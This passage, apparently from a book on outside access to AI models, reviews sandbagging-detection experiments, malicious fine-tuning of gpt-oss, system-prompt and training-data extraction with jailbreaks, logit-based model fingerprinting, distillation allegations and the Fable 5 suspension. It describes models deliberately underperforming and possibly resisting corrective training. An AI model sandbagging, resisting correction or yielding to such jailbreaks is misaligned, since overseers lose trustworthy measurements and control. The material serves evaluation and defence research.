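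Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking tasks after training on one science question, but Oak, which was holding back only on hacking, did not improve on them after training on other subjects. Training the models not to refuse did not help, although earlier studies had reported success with it. Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

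They recommend focusing less on detecting sandbagging and more on removing it, by training the model on correct answers before measuring a dangerous ability. This seems right when the aim is to learn what a model can do. A false alarm then does little harm, because if a benign model improves with training, the improvement still shows what an attacker could get from it. The advice doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether something has gone wrong in a model's training.

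Following the advice also requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for an open-ended research project. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might also resist the training. It could do well on the training tasks but keep underperforming elsewhere, or avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning found nothing to reward. Cedar and Oak had only learned when to imitate a weaker model, and neither resisted in these ways. Both also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The game involved ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and one team of testers, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

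### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Testing the released version would have revealed little about the risk, because that version refuses harmful requests. It scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats only because it refused to answer.

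The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and left general ability intact. They then trained the model in biology, with web browsing, and in hacking, with practice challenges like those in security competitions. They deliberately both revealed abilities the model already had and taught it new ones, which makes sense because an attacker would do both.

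Wallace and colleagues compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that had its refusals removed. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. The version trained for hacking did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

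The comparison with other open models is somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, since the researchers didn't give the other models the same malicious training. Those models might have matched gpt-oss if they had been trained that way too.

One side result is relevant to whether developers can limit a model's abilities by leaving knowledge out of its training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's initial training. The researchers found that its biology scores were similar to those of o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the data appears to have had little effect, but this comparison doesn't show whether removing nearly all of it would work.

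This is much better evidence about the worst case than a failed prompt, because OpenAI had its best training methods, plenty of money and a reason to look hard. But its search could still have missed something, and later attackers can use methods that nobody had in 2025 on weights that OpenAI can't take back. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the real danger, such as questions about laboratory work, and nobody measured whether a novice could actually do more with the model than without it. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and SecureBio's involvement helps with that only for the biology.

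### How much access an audit needs

Few outside auditors have had this kind of access. According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models up to January 2024 had mostly looked at inputs and outputs. They consider this insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model will also miss harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

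Developers object that deeper access could leak their secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could grant de facto white-box access, or have auditors work at their offices under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors already work on-site in a similar way.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least black-box access. If a system gives a discriminatory answer to an auditor's question, that is clear evidence that it discriminates, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The same test still works after the developer changes the training method, costs less to repeat, and doesn't expose proprietary code or data. An auditor can also run it before the system goes on sale.

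The two papers disagree less than it may seem. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions and whether it followed good practice, and that auditors will often need more access, such as to token probabilities. Casper and colleagues say that audits should have more access when society wants more scrutiny. The papers still disagree about how much access a typical audit needs. Cen and Alur think full access to everything behind a system is often unnecessary, and that audits tailored to each system's details won't scale.

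The right answer probably depends on what the auditor wants to know. A regulator checking whether the bank's assistant gives worse advice to customers with foreign names should test the version customers use, with its system prompt and classifiers in place, rather than a fine-tuned copy that no customer talks to. Black-box access is enough for a good test of this kind. But if the auditor wants to know whether the model's weights hold knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the unlearning experiments show that prompts can miss nearly all of it.

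The sandbagging game complicates the case for more access but doesn't refute it. The testers had the weights from the start but did terribly until they could train the models. Even then they didn't do much better, partly because they had no agreed standard for how large a gain should count as suspicious.

Cen and Alur's main proposal could help here. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and sets in advance how much evidence would overturn it. Suppose the presumption is that a model is not sandbagging, and the auditor rejects it if one demonstration raises the score by more than 20 points. That rule would have caught Oak on the hacking tasks and cleared Baobab on the science questions. A limit of 5 points would have condemned Baobab and the comparison model as well. (It is easy to pick 20 once we know the answers, and neither limit would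 have coped with noughts and crosses.)

For a model that might help someone build a weapon, a government could also presume that the dangerous ability is there and require the developer to show otherwise. A few hundred failed prompts would not be enough. A serious attempt to bring out the ability through malicious fine-tuning would come closer if it failed, but only someone who can train the model can make that attempt.

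## What outsiders can copy or infer through the interface

Auditors usually work with the provider's permission, but customers with no special access can also learn things that the provider or operator meant to keep private. A rival company can train its own model on the answers it gets from the provider's model.

### Hidden system prompts

The bank's assistant may repeat its hidden system prompt if a customer asks in the right way. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often this works. They gave 11 models hidden prompts from three public collections and sent each model short requests in separate conversations. They counted a prompt as recovered if their best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. On average they recovered 86% of the prompts from GPT-4, 95% from the largest Llama 2 model and 68% from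 Alpaca-7B, the most resistant of the 11. Recovering one GPT-4 prompt cost less than $1.

A model may also invent a plausible prompt, so an attacker needs a way to check the result. Invented prompts tend to change from one request to the next, while a real one stays much the same. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how much of the true prompt each answer contained, based on how closely the answers agreed. For most of the models they attacked, more than 90% of the guesses it rated highly were correct.

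A recovered prompt can also help identify the model behind a product. The researchers ran their guesses at each prompt on six candidate models and chose the model whose answers most resembled the product's. They identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

With small changes to the method, they also obtained what appeared to be the system prompts of Bing Chat, ChatGPT and other commercial products. They could check the result against a published prompt only for Claude 3, and it was a close match. All of these models are now old. More capable models leaked their prompts slightly more often, but a correlation of 0.28 across 11 models is too weak to mean much.

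Some providers now publish their system prompts. xAI started doing so after Grok's outbursts in 2025, when it needed to regain public trust. Publishing a prompt also reveals less if a determined customer can get most of the text anyway. The bank doesn't have to publish its prompt, but the prompt should contain nothing that would do harm if a customer read it, such as a password or the largest refund the assistant may offer.

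### Text from the training data

A model's weights also store some of its training text, which the model can reproduce. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the text extraction. They usually test for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from a document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. This rarely works on a chatbot, because it was later trained to answer people rather than continue their text.

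In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr used a simple jailbreak to recover more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. A later version of the work added a second method, fine-tuning the model until it went back to continuing text. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its training data, so the team compared the output with a large collection of text that had probably been part of it. They accepted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

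In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get much longer texts out of four commercial models. They chose 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, mostly because an open-weight Llama model was known to have memorised them. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough to the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used Best-of-N jailbreaking, the method of repeated small changes described earlier.

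They measured success with

recall = words in long matching passages / words in the book

A passage counted only if it had at least 100 matching words. Two matching runs of 60 and 50 words with five non-matching words between them would count as one passage of 110 words, but a run of 60 words alone would not count. A match this long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model that had never read the book could guess each word correctly half the time, it would get 100 in a row right about once in 10³⁰ tries.

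The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures come from each model's most successful run, and the settings differed, so they aren't a fair ranking. The book is also an extreme case, because most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright.

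Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, but companies routinely retire old models, so the removal may have been unrelated to the results. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

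The results could matter in court. Judges in two American cases found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court, in a ruling now under appeal, found that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies.

### How wide the model is

An interface that returns token probabilities can reveal a fact about the model's internal structure. At each step the model condenses the context into a list of d numbers, called a hidden vector, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

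scores = W × h

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d, the model's width, is only a few thousand, so W is tall and narrow. Every list of scores must be a weighted sum of W's d columns. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

Suppose a model has five tokens and d = 2. The table shows its scores after three prompts that produce different hidden vectors.

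| Token | Row of W | Scores when h = (1, 2) | Scores when h = (3, 1) | Scores when h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of scores. But in every row, the third score is twice the second minus the first (for token D, 2 × 7 − 4 = 10), so the third prompt adds no new information, nor would any further prompt. The number of columns that aren't mixtures of the others is called the rank. Here it is 2, the same as d. With a real model, an outsider collects columns of scores until the rank stops growing, and the final rank is the model's width.

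Interfaces usually return log probabilities instead of raw scores. The two differ by the same amount for every token, so subtracting one token's log probability from all the others cancels that amount.

Relations between the scores can also serve as a signature of the model. In the toy model, the score for C equals the score for A plus the score for B, whatever the prompt. If that stopped being true, a customer would know that the provider had changed W, even if it hadn't announced a new version.

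This method can't reveal the whole model. Doubling every number in W and halving every number in h gives the same scores, so an outsider can't work out W exactly. The many layers that compute h also stay hidden.

In 2024 two teams applied the idea to commercial models. One, led by Nicholas Carlini, spent less than $20 to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, up to changes of the kind just described. The other, led by Matthew Finlayson, estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096. Researchers can check such a method on open-weight models, whose widths are public. The interfaces didn't return full lists of scores, so the teams reconstructed them from many queries. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make this harder. Hosted fine-tuning can also leak information, because the training results a provider reports to a customer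 depend on the model's private probabilities.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including its memorised text, its safeguards and abilities that nobody has thought to test. Distillation instead trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. The student has its own weights, may have a different design, and learns the teacher's behaviour only as far as the collected answers show it.

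In the simplest version, the distiller sends the teacher many questions and fine-tunes the student on the replies, with the same supervised loss that the bank would use to teach its house style. AI companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and they have the advantage of being able to train the student on the teacher's full probabilities. If the teacher would continue a sentence with a particular word 70% of the time, its owner can read that number directly, but an outsider who sees only sampled words would need about 100 samples to estimate it to within nine points. This is one reason distillation through an interface takes so many requests.

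The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for it, both of which suit reinforcement learning. Distillers particularly want the teacher's chain of thought because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so providers have a commercial reason to hide it.

Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that an attacker can also use a distilled copy to try to recover training data or to design inputs that fool the original model. Providers can do little about a copy once it exists. They can close the accounts that collected the answers, but the attacker already has the answers.

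### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported an attack of about 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare.

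In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much higher numbers and brings the number of accused companies to seven. The table lists its counts beside those from February.

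| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
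| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company is SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The periods differ in length, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as coming from their own models. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If Anthropic is right, some customers who had chosen a Chinese model unknowingly sent their code, passwords and company documents to an American company.

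The US government has taken Anthropic's side. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies, including StepFun, which isn't on Anthropic's list, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

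The accused companies have said little in the available coverage. CNN asked the three companies for comment, but its February report, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026), includes no reply from them. Alibaba hadn't answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is widely used, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't address the charge, which concerns fake accounts and breaches of Anthropic's terms.

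### What the evidence supports

Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses, account metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

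If these descriptions are accurate, they are good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale. But Anthropic has published only summaries of its records, so outsiders can't check the details. The records also can't show directly how much the answers improved anyone's model, because any training happened on other companies' computers.

If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges alleged in February would total 16 billion tokens. A large model might learn from 10 trillion tokens in its first round of training, over 600 times as many, so the accused companies still had to build capable base models themselves. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little data, and 16 billion well-chosen tokens would be a huge fine-tuning set. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation could deliver large gains with fewer exchanges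 than these companies collected. That seems plausible, but an independent test would be more convincing.

The government's advisory adds limited independent support. It says DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and months after R1 came out. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of this, but the dates as given don't fit. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can run without an OpenAI account. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they make it hard to rely on the advisory for details.

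Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the campaigns. It supports US limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that Chinese progress owes much to distillation and so doesn't prove that the limits have failed. Critics point out that American AI companies are themselves accused of taking other people's work. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic is claiming fair use. These accusations may make Anthropic's complaint less sympathetic, but they don't affect whether the fake accounts existed.

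It is also unclear how long the advantage from distillation lasts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at stopping the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Losing access to a better teacher does hurt a student that depends on its fresh answers, but the student keeps what it has already learned, and its developers can keep training it by other means.

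Anthropic's warning that a distilled model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards is easier to assess. It makes sense, because a company that collects only Claude's answers to programming problems gives its student model no examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon. But the company could train its own refusals into the student, as other developers do.

### Making the answers less useful

Providers first try to identify distillers. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts suggest data collection, even if each request, such as one for help with data analysis, looks harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. These signs can mislead, since the bank's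 assistant also runs overnight. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, and may ask for proof of identity.

Providers also change what the interface returns. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful to a student model than the full reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that lead up to Claude's hidden reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to expose it. These measures can inconvenience honest developers, who may want to read the full reasoning to find out why their product gave a bad answer.

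The agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic took a similar approach when it weakened Fable 5's answers to suspected distillers without disclosing it. A distiller who doesn't know about the change may train on bad data for weeks. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get the same bad answers and no error message.

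## Who decides which lever an outsider may use

The provider of a hosted model decides who may prompt it, who may fine-tune it, and what happens to people who break its rules. It can also withdraw access, as OpenAI is doing with self-serve fine-tuning. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this control. Even a provider that keeps the weights private can be overruled, as Anthropic was in June 2026.

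### What a provider controls

The bank accepts the provider's terms of use when it opens an account. Such terms typically forbid fraud, weapons work and attempts to get around the safeguards. The terms alone don't prevent violations, so the provider keeps logs to find out who is breaking them. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this hurts its relations with customers but allows the company to study jailbreaks and counter them. A bank that has promised its own customers confidentiality might well object to the requirement.

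If a provider finds abuse in its logs, it can close the account. Providers check identities partly to stop the same person from opening another account the next day. Identity checks also let providers give trusted users fewer restrictions. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

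Most of these controls depend on requests passing through the provider's servers.

| Control | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | A licence may still apply, but the provider can't see who breaks it |
| Logs | Only the person running the model can keep them |
| Account bans | No effect |
| Classifiers around the model | Work only if the person running the model installs them |
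| Identity checks | Can restrict the first download, but not later copies |
| Fewer restrictions for vetted users | No effect, because everyone has the same version |
| Refusal training | Remains in the weights until someone removes it |

The last row guarantees little, as the thousands of altered open-weight models online show, but it still matters to honest businesses. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, quoted by iAfrica, says a company that hosts an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in".

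A provider's controls also apply only to its own customers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can take the same request to another. FAR.AI therefore published a minimum standard for safeguards along with its test results. The standard lists publicly documented attacks that any leading model should withstand, but FAR.AI stresses that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

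### Where a classifier draws the line

After Fable 5's troubles in June, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It has four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or breaking into a company's network at its own request. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
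- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow this but still blocks a large fraction of it.
- Benign use, such as debugging, which should get through.

Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, and the second increase can be much larger because attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones stops 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests. If the provider widens the margin so that those rates rise to 99% and 2%, the classifier stops four more attacks and about 15,000 more harmless requests.

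Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage those four could do. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a much larger margin than in any earlier launch.

### Fable 5 is launched and suspended

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was told. When a request looked like work on building advanced language models, Fable 5 gave a weaker answer, and the user was not told.

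AI Central's *Grounded* reports that Anthropic had disclosed this practice in one paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page document about the model. Developers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way.

Anthropic quickly backed down and had dropped the covert policy by 10 June, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. It apologised and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 handled a request instead, but it kept the restriction on AI development.

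The next dispute was about a jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House of concerns that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based largely on anonymous officials. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

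At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central, software that called either model got an error message directing it to Opus 4.8. Businesses that had built assistants on Fable 5 had a few hours' warning at most.

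*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI companies should now consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A provider that had already been checking nationality could have kept serving its American customers, but all of them would have had to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

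### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's case in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *US Blocks Anthropic AI Models; Company Disables Fable 5, Mythos*. The report of the jailbreak came from a tester that both Anthropic and the government trusted. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks says Amodei refused. Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, then said a jailbreak of the same technology wasn't serious. He said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

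*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company, saying its "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The directive gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that stops nearly all new releases. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe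 models, but wants this done under a law with a transparent and fair process. Its statement doesn't mention the request to withdraw the model voluntarily.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws in tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

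Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report and told The Atlantic that the model seemed to be doing ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight*. More than 100 security executives and experts urged the administration to ease the restrictions.

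Anthropic has the better evidence about what the demonstration achieved. If Haiku 4.5 can do the same thing, taking Fable 5 away from an attacker gains very little, and an American export control doesn't restrict Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model. The government's case is stronger on what the demonstration left open. A successful jailbreak shows only the minimum that the technique can do. An official who has seen safeguards fail on easy flaws has reason to ask whether they would hold on hard ones, and at that point would have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's assurances. That is a good argument for a few days of joint testing, but a weaker one for an order that took effect immediately and came without details.

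### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A group of US organisations had already received approval on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic says the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about the model being too restrictive even at its first release.

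Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is a notable concession, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to share significant jailbreaks quickly, and to monitor reports of them around the clock. These commitments are voluntary, and the company still wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

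### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the June jailbreak was. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to provide one. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

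| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

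The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain matters most because it limits how much the other scores can count. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what other tools already offer, it makes little difference how easy it is to find or how many tasks it covers, because the attacker could use those tools instead. The provider should still address a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain, but can do so through ordinary policies and security ratings.

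Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make a hosted model find one type of flaw in online shops. The capability gain might be 2, because the model finds flaws that other public tools usually miss, though less reliably than it would without safeguards. The method works on many shops but only for that type of flaw, which suggests a scope of 1. Ease of deployment is 1 because a skilled user has to guide the model. Ease of discovery is 0 because the researcher needed weeks of expensive testing and told only the provider.

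The next table follows this invented jailbreak over time.

| | When she reports it | After someone posts it online with a script | After a free scanner finds the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | Doesn't matter, because the gain is 0 |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three columns. A rating can therefore go out of date in either direction.

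A similar draft that Anthropic published in July makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that leads a model to it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. The draft also lets raters raise a final rating but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, when a narrow technique turns up one devastating flaw.

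Because the baseline moves, every capable model released with weak safeguards makes jailbreaks of better-protected models look less serious, even though the possible damage hasn't shrunk. The framework is probably still right for deciding what a provider should fix first, but it would be a poor measure of the total danger.

The scale also wouldn't have settled the argument in June. On Anthropic's evidence the capability gain was zero, while Sacks thought the jailbreak gave access to a cyberweapon. Because the capability-gain score determines the others and the two sides disagreed about it, someone independent would have to assign it. Anthropic is a founding member of the forum, and Tom's Hardware notes that the two drafts strongly resemble each other but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the second. Critics might understandably distrust a scale that Anthropic may have helped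 write and that gives zero to the company's most embarrassing jailbreak.

The framework is only at version 1.0. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the forum advises against relying on it in the meantime.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

European law has to specify who is responsible for a model after an outsider changes its weights. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, among other duties. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

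The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A business often can't find out or estimate the original figure. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the business then uses a third of the legal threshold instead:

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

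For other general-purpose models the fallback is a hundred times lower, about 3.3 × 10²².

A common estimate of the computing that training needs is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about 1/55,000 of the higher threshold and 1/550 of the lower one. The bank's house-style job of 1.8 million tokens would take about 10¹⁸ operations. To reach 3.3 × 10²⁴ with a model of this size, a customer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, which is closer to building a new model than to fine-tuning one.

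The Commission presented the threshold as an indication rather than a rigid test, and expected few modifications to reach it at first. This works in the bank's favor. It would make little sense to require a bank to document a model it didn't build just because it had trained the model to be polite.

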